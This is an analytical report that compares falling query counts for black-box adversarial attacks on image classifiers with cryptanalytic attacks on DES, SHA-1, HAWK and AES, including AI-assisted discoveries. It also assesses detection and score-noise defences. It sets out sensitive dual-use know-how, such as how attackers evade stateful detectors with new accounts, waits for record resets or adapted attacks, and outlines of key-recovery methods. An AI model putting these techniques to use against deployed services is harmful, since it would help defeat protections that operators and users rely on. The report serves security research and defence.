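Suya and colleagues give the example of Tashiro and colleagues' ODS attack, which had beaten the Square Attack in a targeted test using four surrogate models. They gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. The attacker first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates and sends them to the target, then runs the Square Attack only on the images for which this fails. This combination, based on an idea older than the ODS attack, cut the Square Attack's average from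 2,317 queries to 117. The ODS attack averaged 1,242 and succeeded slightly less often.

Both attackers in the table below target a ResNet-50, but only one has surrogate models. The third row uses the combined attack from *SoK*, and the others use the ODS attack.

| Test | Square Attack, no surrogates | With four surrogates | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, maximum norm | 60 | 78 | −0.4 |
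| Untargeted, Euclidean norm | 647 | 144 | 2.2 |
| Targeted, maximum norm | 2,317 | 117 | 4.3 |
| Targeted, Euclidean norm | 11,647 | 1,285 | 3.2 |

The combined attack might also do better than the ODS attack in the first test, where surrogates save nothing.

More information doesn't guarantee a better attack either. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its probability, and found that it clearly beat the version of NES designed for that setting. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, did better still for most query budgets. Hardly anyone had worked on attacks for this setting, although many real services return only some of the scores. So a high query count may just mean that few people have tried to lower it.

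### Networks trained to resist attack

So far, all the targets have been ordinary networks. On networks hardened by adversarial training, most attacks fail, so the success rate is more informative than the average. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested black-box attacks on hardened ImageNet networks with a maximum-norm bound of 4/255:

| Hardened network | Square Attack | BASES, ten ordinary surrogates | AutoAttack |
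|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 2.8% | 43.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.6% | 1.2% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 8.7% | 1.3% | 26.0% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, finds adversarial examples for roughly three times as many images as the Square Attack, so the black-box attack misses many that exist. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same bound, the Square Attack failed on only 0.3% of images in its original tests and averaged 652 queries. The query caps may differ, but a larger budget seems unlikely to close a gap of that size.

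BASES loses even more, succeeding on 81.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 2.8% against the hardened one. In a separate test, apparently with a larger bound, doubling its queries raised its success on the hardened network only from 13.8% to 14.1%. Changing the surrogates helped much more against Swin-L. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES hardened surrogates, its success rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above the Square Attack's rate. One of those surrogates was a smaller Swin network hardened by the same method, so the attacker again had a model closely related to the target. But against an ordinary ResNet-50, hardened surrogates cut BASES's success from 81.1% to 17.9%.

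Results on smaller images are similar. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* reports Square Attack tests on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 and 500 queries per image. Normally trained networks kept about 30% accuracy, and an adversarially trained one kept about 68%.

With enough queries, a black-box attacker can sometimes match a white-box one on a hardened network. On a well-known hardened MNIST network, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack 50 times, with up to 20,000 queries per run, so an image that the network never misclassified took a million queries.

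The decline of 3 to 9 bits has therefore been shown only for ordinary networks. On hardened networks, newer attacks succeed on somewhat more images, but most images resist every black-box attack in these tests, so there is no typical query count to compare over time.

### Newer architectures

Newer designs without adversarial training are also harder to attack, but by much less. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks and found that ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted them better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. In the later tests by Krone and colleagues, the Square Attack's median was 1.7 bits higher on ViT-B/16 than on Inception v3, although its average was about the same.

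Label-only attacks show a similar effect. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) compares VGG-16 with EfficientNet-b3, a more recent convolutional network. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's success rate was 40% lower on EfficientNet-b3 than on VGG-16, and the success rate of the paper's own attack, which uses a surrogate, was 32% lower.

### Whether the decline has levelled off

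The decline in queries has largely stopped for score-based attacks without surrogates. The whole fall from NES to the Square Attack happened in 2018 and 2019. Krone and colleagues' RIBA, from 2026, gained only about half a bit on a CIFAR-10 network and nothing on Inception v3. *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, from 2025, still uses the Square Attack as its state-of-the-art query-based attack.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in attacks published up to 2023. Most score-based methods before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both. The later attacks that improved on both counts used surrogate models as well as queries. The best of these was MCG, which later did poorly on transformers in Song and colleagues' tests. The Square Attack remained the best random-search method.

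Label-only attacks kept improving for longer. Between RayS in 2020 and DPAttack in 2026, the median on ResNet-50 fell by 2.8 bits.

Part of the levelling off comes from the test. The Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 is 11 queries, so no later attack can lower it by more than 3.5 bits, and on VGG-16 the median is already 1. An attack that was much better on difficult images would barely change these medians. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend targeted attacks, smaller bounds and hardened networks. Those settings leave far more room for improvement, but too few researchers have used the same hard tests to show whether query counts are still falling there.

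## How cryptanalysis has lowered stated strengths

The number of queries needed for black-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers fell by between 3 and 9 bits within a few years. Some cryptographic schemes have lost far more strength, and others less. Finding a collision in the hash function SHA-1 takes about 19 bits less work than its design figure implied, and in July 2026 a single new attack lowered the strength of the signature scheme HAWK by 42 bits. AES-128 has lost about 2 bits since 2001. How much strength a scheme loses seems to depend mostly on how much regularity its designers left in it.

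### DES

The US government made DES its standard cipher in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with 48 bits from the key, sends the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to alter the other half. That year, Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 2^56 keys in about a day.

Differential cryptanalysis gets around the key by looking at pairs of plaintexts. DES mixes in the key with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and returns 1 if they differ. XORing two inputs a and b with the same key k leaves the difference between them unchanged:

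(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker knows the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. A perfectly even S-box would turn each input difference into each of the 16 possible output differences 4 times in 64. In the first S-box of DES, one input difference produces a particular output difference 16 times in 64.

Biham and Shamir chained such biases. They found a difference that has a probability of about 1/234 of returning to its original form after two rounds, so the step can be repeated. Covering 13 rounds takes six of these successes, with a probability of (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. An attacker with roughly 2^47 chosen plaintexts can expect one pair to match the expected differences through all 13 rounds, and that pair reveals key bits in the remaining rounds. This attack, which they published in 1992, was the first on full DES to beat brute force. Once the attacker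 has the data, the analysis takes only about 2^37 operations.

Two years later Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, disclosed that his team had known about the technique in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. With most other S-boxes, the attack would have required much less work.

The designers seem not to have anticipated linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui presented in 1993. It looks for equations between input bits, output bits and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time. In the fifth S-box, one of the input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when 32 would be even. Matsui linked such equations across 14 rounds and got one that holds with a probability of

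1/2 − 1.19 × 2^−21

Detecting a bias of size b, such as that of a slightly unfair coin, takes on the order of 1/b² samples. Here 1/b² is about 2^41.5, and Matsui's improved attack of 1994 uses 2^43 plaintexts, which the attacker must know but need not choose. Matsui ran it on twelve workstations in fifty days, forty of them spent generating the plaintexts and ciphertexts.

Even so, faster hardware, rather than cryptanalysis, made DES insecure in practice. Hardly any user encrypts 2^43 blocks under one key, let alone gives an attacker the plaintexts. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key by brute force in 56 hours.

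### SHA-1

In 1995 NIST standardised SHA-1, which produces 160-bit fingerprints. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint, and a forger can use one to move a signature from a harmless document to a harmful one. A set of m messages contains about m²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−160, so brute force needs about 2^80 hashes.

SHA-1 has no secret key, so the attacker can see every intermediate value without querying a target. Its 80 steps all draw on just 16 words of the message. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described pairs of messages whose differences cancel out during the computation. By choosing the words carefully, the attacker can guarantee that the early steps go as planned, so only the later ones depend on chance.

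| Year | Result | Hash computations |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brute force, the design figure | 2^80 |
| 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu, on paper | 2^69 |
| 2013 | Marc Stevens, on paper | 2^61 |
| 2017 | First collision (Stevens and colleagues) | 2^63.1 |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision (Leurent and Peyrin) | 2^63.4 |

The first paper lowered SHA-1's stated strength by 11 bits in one step, but nobody produced a collision for another twelve years. In October 2015, an intermediate attack covered all 80 steps of SHA-1's inner function, under easier conditions than a full collision requires. It took ten days on 64 graphics processors. The researchers warned in their abstract, which Schneier reproduced in a 2015 post, that graphics cards made a full collision much cheaper than the industry had assumed.

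The 2017 collision was a pair of different PDF files with the same fingerprint, and it took about four times as much computation as the 2013 estimate. The 2020 attack is more dangerous because the forger can freely choose how each file begins, for instance as two certificates in different names. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin paid about $75,000 for it, and they estimated that an ordinary collision by then took 2^61.2 hash computations.

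Some estimates were wrong. In 2009 a group announced an attack with a complexity of 2^52, then withdrew the paper because of an error in the calculation. The saying that attacks never get worse applies to attacks that work, and a published estimate may describe one that does not.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who issued a message. Its designers published it in 2022 and meant it to withstand quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK had come through 18 months of evaluation. Saarinen (2026) recounts in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that NIST liked HAWK's speed and its use of integer arithmetic only, but asked for more analysis of the underlying mathematical problem.

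That problem amounts to recognising an ordinary grid from an unfamiliar description. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate every point of the plane with whole-number coordinates, because adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every such point. Suppose these vectors are the secret key, and the public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3. The attacker has to find whole-number vectors with those lengths and that inner product, and (1, 2) and (1, 1) would work equally well. This takes a minute in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions intended for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

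A grid has symmetries, such as swapping its two coordinates, which moves every grid point onto a grid point. This swap leaves some directions unchanged and reverses others, so an attacker who knows such a symmetry can split the problem into smaller ones. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) showed that knowing one nontrivial symmetry of the hidden grid would at least halve the problem's dimension and so halve the scheme's security in bits. But the disguise also hides the symmetries, and nobody knew how to find a useful one.

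In July 2026 Straznickas and Weis, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Specialists already knew that HAWK's coordinates are polynomials in a symbol ζ, and that replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power while preserving sums and products. Straznickas and Weis use this flip to construct a second lattice (a grid that may be skewed) from the public key alone. A shortest vector in this lattice reveals a symmetry of HAWK's original lattice. For HAWK-512, the hardest remaining step is to find shortest vectors in 257 dimensions.

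Finding shortest vectors still takes exponential time, so the larger versions remain impractical to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the figures for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge. A report by The Hacker News (2026) gives the figures for the other two, in logic gates.

| Version | Estimated cost before | After | Fall in bits |
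|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half, but the exponents fall by only 28% to 41%. One reason is that a smaller dimension reduces only part of the exponent. The new figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 imply about 0.29 bits per dimension plus a fixed 34 bits or so.

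In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) instead describes HAWK-512 as falling from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits and, speculatively, to 81. But that target counts trial encryptions, each of which takes tens of thousands of gates. Measured in gates, the target is about 2^143, NIST's estimate for a 128-bit AES key search. HAWK-512 used to exceed that by about 7 bits and now falls short by about 35.

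The attack on HAWK-256 can be run in practice, and The Hacker News reports that it is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It produces a key that signs messages correctly but is not the owner's original secret, much as (1, 2) and (1, 1) would work in the small example.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result concerns AES-128, which encrypts in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts routinely attack shortened versions of a cipher to gauge its security margin. Derbez, Fouque and Jean published the best earlier attack on seven rounds in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013). Their attacker computes forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext, then checks whether the results match an entry in a large table that describes the middle rounds. The variant that Anthropic started from takes about 2^99 operations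 and 2^105 chosen plaintexts.

To reach the middle rounds, the attacker has to guess nine bytes of the key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains how to avoid guessing one of these bytes, which has 256 possible values. The new attack can do this because the AES S-box has a mathematical structure that an arbitrary table would lack. The S-box first inverts the byte in a number system with 256 elements.

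Ordinary fractions show why inversion helps. For four numbers a, b, c and d, the cross-ratio is

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 4/3. Adding 1 to each number and inverting gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, whose cross-ratio is also 4/3. Adding any other amount before inverting gives the same result, as long as nothing is divided by zero. If the amount is an unknown key byte, the attacker can therefore compare cross-ratios without guessing the byte. Maps built from additions, multiplications and inversions of this sort are called Möbius transformations, and Anthropic named its fingerprint the Möbius Bridge after them.

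Computing the fingerprint naively takes enough work to cancel the whole saving. Further shortcuts make the attack 200 to 800 times faster than before, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, which leaves about 2^90 operations. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take a device encrypting a billion blocks a second about a quadrillion years to produce.

Nobody can run such an attack, so the speed-up is a projection from the attack's parts. Anthropic ran the complete method only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. The best attack on all ten rounds is still the one at 2^126.1, and Aumasson suspects that the most informative result is that the model found nothing better against the full cipher.

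### Finding attacks with AI

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work on both attacks, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The HAWK attack took around 60 hours, and the person supervising the model was not an expert on lattices. One copy of the model dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. On AES, the model first reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new.

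The ingredients of the HAWK attack were mostly familiar to HAWK's own designers, as Saarinen remarks. It's a little surprising that two years of expert review missed it. One explanation is that there aren't many people who can do such reviews, and new schemes keep arriving. If so, AI will bring down the strengths of lightly studied schemes fastest. Several results from 2026 fit this:

- Five models tested on *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 tasks mostly taken from old NIST competitions, broke between 6 and 12 of the full-strength schemes for which no practical attack was known, according to The Hacker News.
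- The Chinese company MiniMax reported in November that an internal model had found collisions in Waterfall-256, a former hash candidate, in 0.045 seconds. It recovered an equivalent key for ROLLO-I-128, which had reached the second round of a NIST competition, in about six seconds. Some of the company's other breaks exploit programming errors in the reference code, so they say little about the designs.
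- Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents test published constructions and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or claims. The hard problems underneath survived. The faults lay in how the designers had built on them, for example by exposing a relation that the scheme had to hide.

Much larger falls are possible on weakened versions of ciphers. Anthropic reports recovering keys from a version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds, using fewer than 2^30 plaintexts. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs, so data complexity fell by nearly 70 bits. Anthropic has not yet published the details and says that some keys are harder to recover than others.

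Checking an attack takes longer than finding it. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was right. A month before the HAWK result, four cryptographers had argued that HAWK could be broken in polynomial time if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days and a few hundred prompts implementing their attack. In a tiny version with n = 8, the doubtful step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. With n = 16, it failed in all 51, and the quantity that determines the number of attempts had grown about 360-fold, so the attack did not run in polynomial time. One of the four, Cong Ling, later wrote to NIST's mailing list that AI had outpaced his group twice, first by refuting this attack and then by finding a better one.

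Aumasson nevertheless doubts that language models will break established ciphers. Public-key schemes such as HAWK need mathematical structure to work, and attackers can exploit that structure. Designers of symmetric ciphers, where both sides share one key, try to leave no such structure, and researchers have spent decades looking for any that remains. The results so far are consistent with Aumasson's view, but it is still a prediction about the kind of progress that Schneier called "not at all predictable".

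### Spare rounds, longer keys and deadlines

Cryptographers expect attacks to improve, so they take precautions such as including more rounds than any known attack can break. In 2000, researchers already had an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, which took about 2^120 operations and nearly every possible plaintext. Twenty-six years later, attacking seven rounds takes about 2^90 operations, and the best shortcut attacks still break no more than seven. (An attack that takes 2^126.1 operations covers all ten, but it is essentially an accelerated brute-force search.) The three spare rounds have so far been enough to protect the full cipher from shortcut attacks. They also slow down every encryption, and Aumasson has argued that many ciphers have more spare rounds than they need.

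Longer keys offset faster computers. AES-256 has 14 rounds where AES-128 has 10, so it takes about 40% longer to run, while brute force takes 2^128 times as long. When 56-bit keys became too short, DES users could switch to triple DES, which has 112 bits of strength and takes three times as much computation.

Under NIST's 2020 key-management rules, 112 bits of strength is enough to protect new data until the end of 2030, and the minimum is 128 from 2031. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul (2001) published a formula for such dates. They assumed that DES was adequate in 1982, that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. A cipher therefore needs 12/18 + 1/10, or about 0.77, extra bits a year, which brings the total to roughly 90 bits in 2026. They assumed no progress in attacks on good symmetric ciphers, but for RSA and similar public-key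 systems they assumed that better methods would halve the attacker's work every 18 months, on top of hardware gains.

This is the closest cryptography comes to allowing for better attacks in advance. It works when progress is gradual, but a formula like this would not have predicted the 11 bits of security that SHA-1 lost in 2005, or the 42 that HAWK lost.

When an algorithm suddenly loses strength, the only option left is to retire it. NIST withdrew DES in 2005 and has told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack. Browser makers planned to reject SHA-1 signatures sooner, by 2017. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack on their scheme and withdrew it within a day, because doubling the parameters would have made it uncompetitive. No one had deployed HAWK, so it didn't need replacing. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn.

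A widely used scheme is harder to retire. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an expert panel found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, many more than older attacks need. The panel still advised users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

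### How far the comparison with query counts holds

The main similarity between the two fields is that estimates of an attack's difficulty hold only while attackers ignore some regularity, and then someone exploits it. Matsui exploited a lopsided S-box, and Straznickas and Weis exploited a sign flip. Against classifiers, attackers exploited the similarity of neighbouring slopes and the weaknesses that separately trained networks share. The generic lower bounds for discrete logarithms failed to protect real systems for the same reason.

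The sizes of the declines are not wildly different either:

| Target | Period | Cost | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, computation | 1977–1994 | 2^56 to 2^43 | 13 |
| SHA-1, collision | 1995–2020 | 2^80 to 2^61.2 | 19 |
| HAWK-512 | 2022–2026 | 2^150 to 2^108 | 42 |
| AES-128, all rounds | 2001–2026 | 2^128 to 2^126.1 | 2 |
| Inception v3, untargeted queries | 2018–2019 | 2^10.8 to 2^7.6 | 3 |
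| Inception v3, targeted queries | 2017–2019 | 2^21 to 2^12.2 | 9 |

The cryptographic rows count computation and the last two rows count queries, so only the last column can be compared across all rows, and only roughly. The classifiers differ from the cryptographic schemes in where they started. An attacker could already make the 2^21 queries needed in 2017, whereas HAWK-512 is still impractical to break after losing 42 bits.

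A designer can raise a cipher's initial strength by lengthening the key, and doubling the key's length squares the work of a brute-force search. No known classifier setting has that effect. Using larger images doesn't, because query counts rise far more slowly than the number of pixels. Adversarial training protects many images, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and nobody knows how to square the attacker's work by doubling the amount of training.

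Cryptographers can't always add strength easily, either. Doubling HAWK's size would have restored its security but removed the reason for using it. The new quantum lattice attack raises a broader concern, that increasing a scheme's size may add much less strength than expected. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n doubles the strength in bits. But CIRG gives a running time of roughly n^(log n) for the quantum attack. Ignoring the enormous constants, going from n = 256 to n = 512 would then increase the running time only from 2^64 to 2^81. This illustrates the concern but isn't an estimate for ML-KEM, which keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components.

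The comparison is also weak because a single number describes a cipher's strength much better than a classifier's. DES has 4 weak keys and 12 "semi-weak" ones among 2^56, so a user who picks a key at random will practically never get one. The number of queries needed to fool a classifier varies enormously from image to image. For instance, the Square Attack's initial stripes fooled VGG-16 on about half of the images with the first query. A cipher would be considered broken if half of its keys could be found on the first guess, however many guesses were needed on average.

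Query counts have one advantage over strengths in bits: researchers measure them by running the attack. The AES result is a calculation that no one will ever check by executing 2^90 steps, and such calculations can be wrong, as the withdrawn SHA-1 estimate and the refuted polynomial attack on HAWK show. A measured query count describes an attack that works, though it may be specific to one network, one bound and one set of images.

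Ciphers like AES have lasted partly because of how they were selected. NIST chose AES from 15 candidates after years of public attacks, and the failed candidates in MiniMax's tests come from the same kind of competition. Inception v3 and ResNet-50 never went through anything similar, because they were designed to recognise photographs accurately, not to resist an adversary. Networks hardened by adversarial training are a fairer comparison with AES. When Djilani and colleagues tried the Square Attack on such networks, most images withstood it. But AutoAttack, which also uses the networks' parameters, succeeded on roughly three times as many images as the Square Attack did, so many of the images that survived the queries were still vulnerable. AES has to remain secure even against an attacker who knows everything about it except the key.

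## Robustness claims stated as query budgets

Some operators and researchers call a classifier robust because an attacker would need more than a certain number of queries to fool it. The claim is only as reliable as that number, and its practical significance depends on what the queries cost.

### What the queries cost

In 2018 Clarifai let customers send 2,500 images to its adult-content filter for free, then charged at least $2.40 per 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues used that rate when they put the cost of a million queries at $2,400. Their NES attack took 11,550 queries for the median image, which would cost about $22 after the free allowance. The Square Attack averaged 197 queries, which would fall within the allowance.

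Part of this fall comes from a change of task, because the NES figure is for targeted attacks and the Square Attack figure is for untargeted ones. The next table separates the two. It gives average query counts instead of medians because the total number of queries needed to attack many images depends on the average.

| Attack | Average queries | Cost of one image | Cost of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
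| NES, targeted | 24,780 | $53 | $59,466 |
| Square Attack, targeted | 4,584 | $5 | $10,996 |
| NES, untargeted | 1,735 | free | $4,158 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 197 | free | $467 |
| BASES, targeted, with 20 surrogates | 3.0 | free | $1.20 |

The first four rows are for Inception v3 with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05, and the last is for VGG-19 with a slightly larger bound. An untargeted NES attack on a single image was already free, at least when it succeeded. Better attacks mattered more to someone who wanted to attack a thousand images or make the model give a particular wrong answer.

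These prices are for a filter with two possible answers, while the query counts are for classifiers with a thousand. But Bhagoji and colleagues used about 200 queries for each attack on Clarifai's filter, so the free allowance would also have covered about twelve of those attacks.

Rate limits were no obstacle either. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, report that Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, a million queries take about nine hours and 197 take less than seven seconds.

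### A limit of 1,000 queries per account

Suppose an operator allows each account 1,000 queries. At an average of 197 queries, one account is enough for about five adversarial images.

That number holds only under several conditions. The attack is untargeted, the bound is 0.05, the service returns exact scores, and the target is as easy to fool as Inception v3. The attacker has one account and no surrogate models, and has to fool whichever images come up. Changing any of these changes the answer:

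- For one chosen wrong class, the Square Attack averages 4,584 queries, so each image takes about five accounts.
- With good surrogates and the three queries that BASES needs, one account is enough for more than 300 images.
- An attacker who can choose among many images can give up on each one after 24 queries, the Square Attack's median. The account then pays for 41 attempts, and about 20 of them succeed.

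The operator also has to decide whether the limit applies per day or for the life of the account. With a daily limit of five images, an attacker with ten accounts gets fifty a day.

Suppose the operator limited each account to 1,000 queries in 2018, when an untargeted NES attack averaged 1,735 queries per image. One account usually didn't have enough queries to attack an average image. To restrict the Square Attack to the same output per account, the operator would have to lower the limit to about 114. The lower limit would also restrict honest customers, whereas a cipher's designer can respond to better attacks by lengthening the key.

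### Detecting similar queries

An attacker's queries are mostly slight variations on one picture, a pattern that ordinary customers seldom produce. Chen and colleagues proposed detecting this pattern by keeping a record of each account's recent queries. A small neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. If a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 nearest pictures in the account's record, the operator closes the account. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the training pictures would trigger a false alarm.

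"Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" measures its defence by the number of detections before an attack succeeds, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. The tests used CIFAR-10 and targeted attacks with a perturbation bound of 0.05, and the attacker saw only labels, not scores. NES succeeded on every image but took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections.

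Both cases average 51 queries per detection. This is about the fewest possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and starts afresh after each detection. In effect, the defence limits each account to about 51 similar pictures, so an attack that uses fewer queries needs proportionally fewer accounts. An attack with 197 similar queries would need about four accounts. DPAttack, the label-only attack from 2026, has a median of 39 queries on a standard ImageNet network, so half of its attacks would finish before the detector could flag them.

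Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise their queries. The most effective succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections on average. Such an attacker would need more than a year to avoid every detection with a single account if the detector stored queries for 100 hours. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker would have to pay for about 970,000 queries, or $1,500 at Google's price, compared with $20 without the defence. An attack with 197 queries, detected at the usual rate, would cost roughly $50 by the same calculation.

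The detector can't catch attacks prepared entirely on surrogate models, so the proposed defense combines it with a network trained on other networks' adversarial examples. Adding this network made one simple transfer attack almost useless but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Blacklight

Closing accounts achieves little if the attacker can open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that the earlier detector flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries, as expected from one detection per 51 queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded on 78% to 100% of images.

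Blacklight compares each query with earlier queries from all customers, and rejects suspicious ones instead of closing accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a one-way hash of every short run of pixels, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match hashes in an earlier fingerprint, the service rejects the query.

Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight defence on four datasets, including ImageNet, against five attacks: the score-based and label-only versions of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the Parsimonious attack. Blacklight detected all five, most within seven queries, and none produced an adversarial example within 100,000 queries. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%. The fastest workaround they found was to wait for Blacklight's daily record reset after each rejected query, which would take about three years.

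The three-year figure also depends on a query count. It comes from HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, which needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets. Over three years, that is nearly one day per query. At the same rate, an attack that needed 39 queries would take less than six weeks.

Unusually, Li and colleagues allowed for better attacks in advance. They assumed that existing attacks need between a thousand and a million queries, but they also simulated attacks needing 500, 100, 50 or 10 by keeping only a fraction of each recorded attack's queries. At 50 queries, Blacklight detected every instance of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack instances. At 10 queries, it detected between 31% and 100%, depending on the attack. Going from 1,000 queries to 10 is a factor of 100, or a margin of 6.6 bits, larger than the fall in untargeted query counts since ZOO.

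The margin didn't help, because attackers found another way to beat the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six known attacks to this kind of defence and tested them on four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 scheme. Against each detector, the best adapted attack succeeded almost every time on several datasets. Before they were adapted, the attacks had almost never succeeded against the strongest detector. The adapted attacks also worked against several modified detectors.

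### False alarms

Making a detector stricter also makes it reject more honest customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on how often a broad class of these detectors can catch attacks, and analysed the trade-off with false alarms.

The severity of a detector's trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks depends on the images its customers submit. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested Blacklight on 7,000 ordinary pictures, including 2,000 stills from fixed cameras, which look nearly identical to each other. With its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 42% of the ordinary queries in the ImageNet tests, compared with 0.1% in its own paper. After tuning, it made practically no false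 alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries.

When their own detector finds a group of similar queries, it also checks how the score of the original class changes over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift, whereas the scores of camera stills mostly just fluctuate. In tests with the Boundary Attack, SimBA, the Square Attack and two versions of HopSkipJump, the detector caught nearly all attack queries. The false alarm rate averaged 6% on ImageNet and reached 9% in the worst test.

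Lee and colleagues also tested their first check against two of the adapted attacks from 2023, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, the same two attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures. The result is encouraging, but they used only 20 pictures per dataset, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They also left out the other four adapted attacks. On CIFAR-10, their versions of the two attacks never succeeded even against Blacklight, so these may not have been the strongest versions.

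Attacks that need few queries are a separate problem because they may finish before the detector identifies them. The detector runs its second check only after 15 similar queries, and on ImageNet it took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack. At a perturbation bound of 0.05, the Square Attack needs a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50.

### Disturbing the scores

Another kind of defence answers every query but makes the scores unreliable. For each query, *Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, multiplies all the class scores by a new random number from 0.5 to 1,000 before the network converts them to probabilities. Since the number is always positive, the top class stays the same and the classifier loses no accuracy.

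Suppose the attacker tries a square that lowers the margin between the top two classes from 4 to 3. If the margin is multiplied by a random factor of 2 on the first query and 5 on the second, the attacker sees it rise from 8 to 15 and discards a good square. The random factors can also make a bad square look good.

The main ImageNet test used ResNet-50, 1,000 pictures, a maximum-norm bound of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. These are the results for four of the five attacks:

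| Attack | Success without defence | Average queries | Success with defence | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 1,406 | 56.9% | 2,651 |
| Bandit attack | 99.6% | 428 | 27.5% | 21 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 314 | 21.4% | 104 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 74 | 48.5% | 14 |

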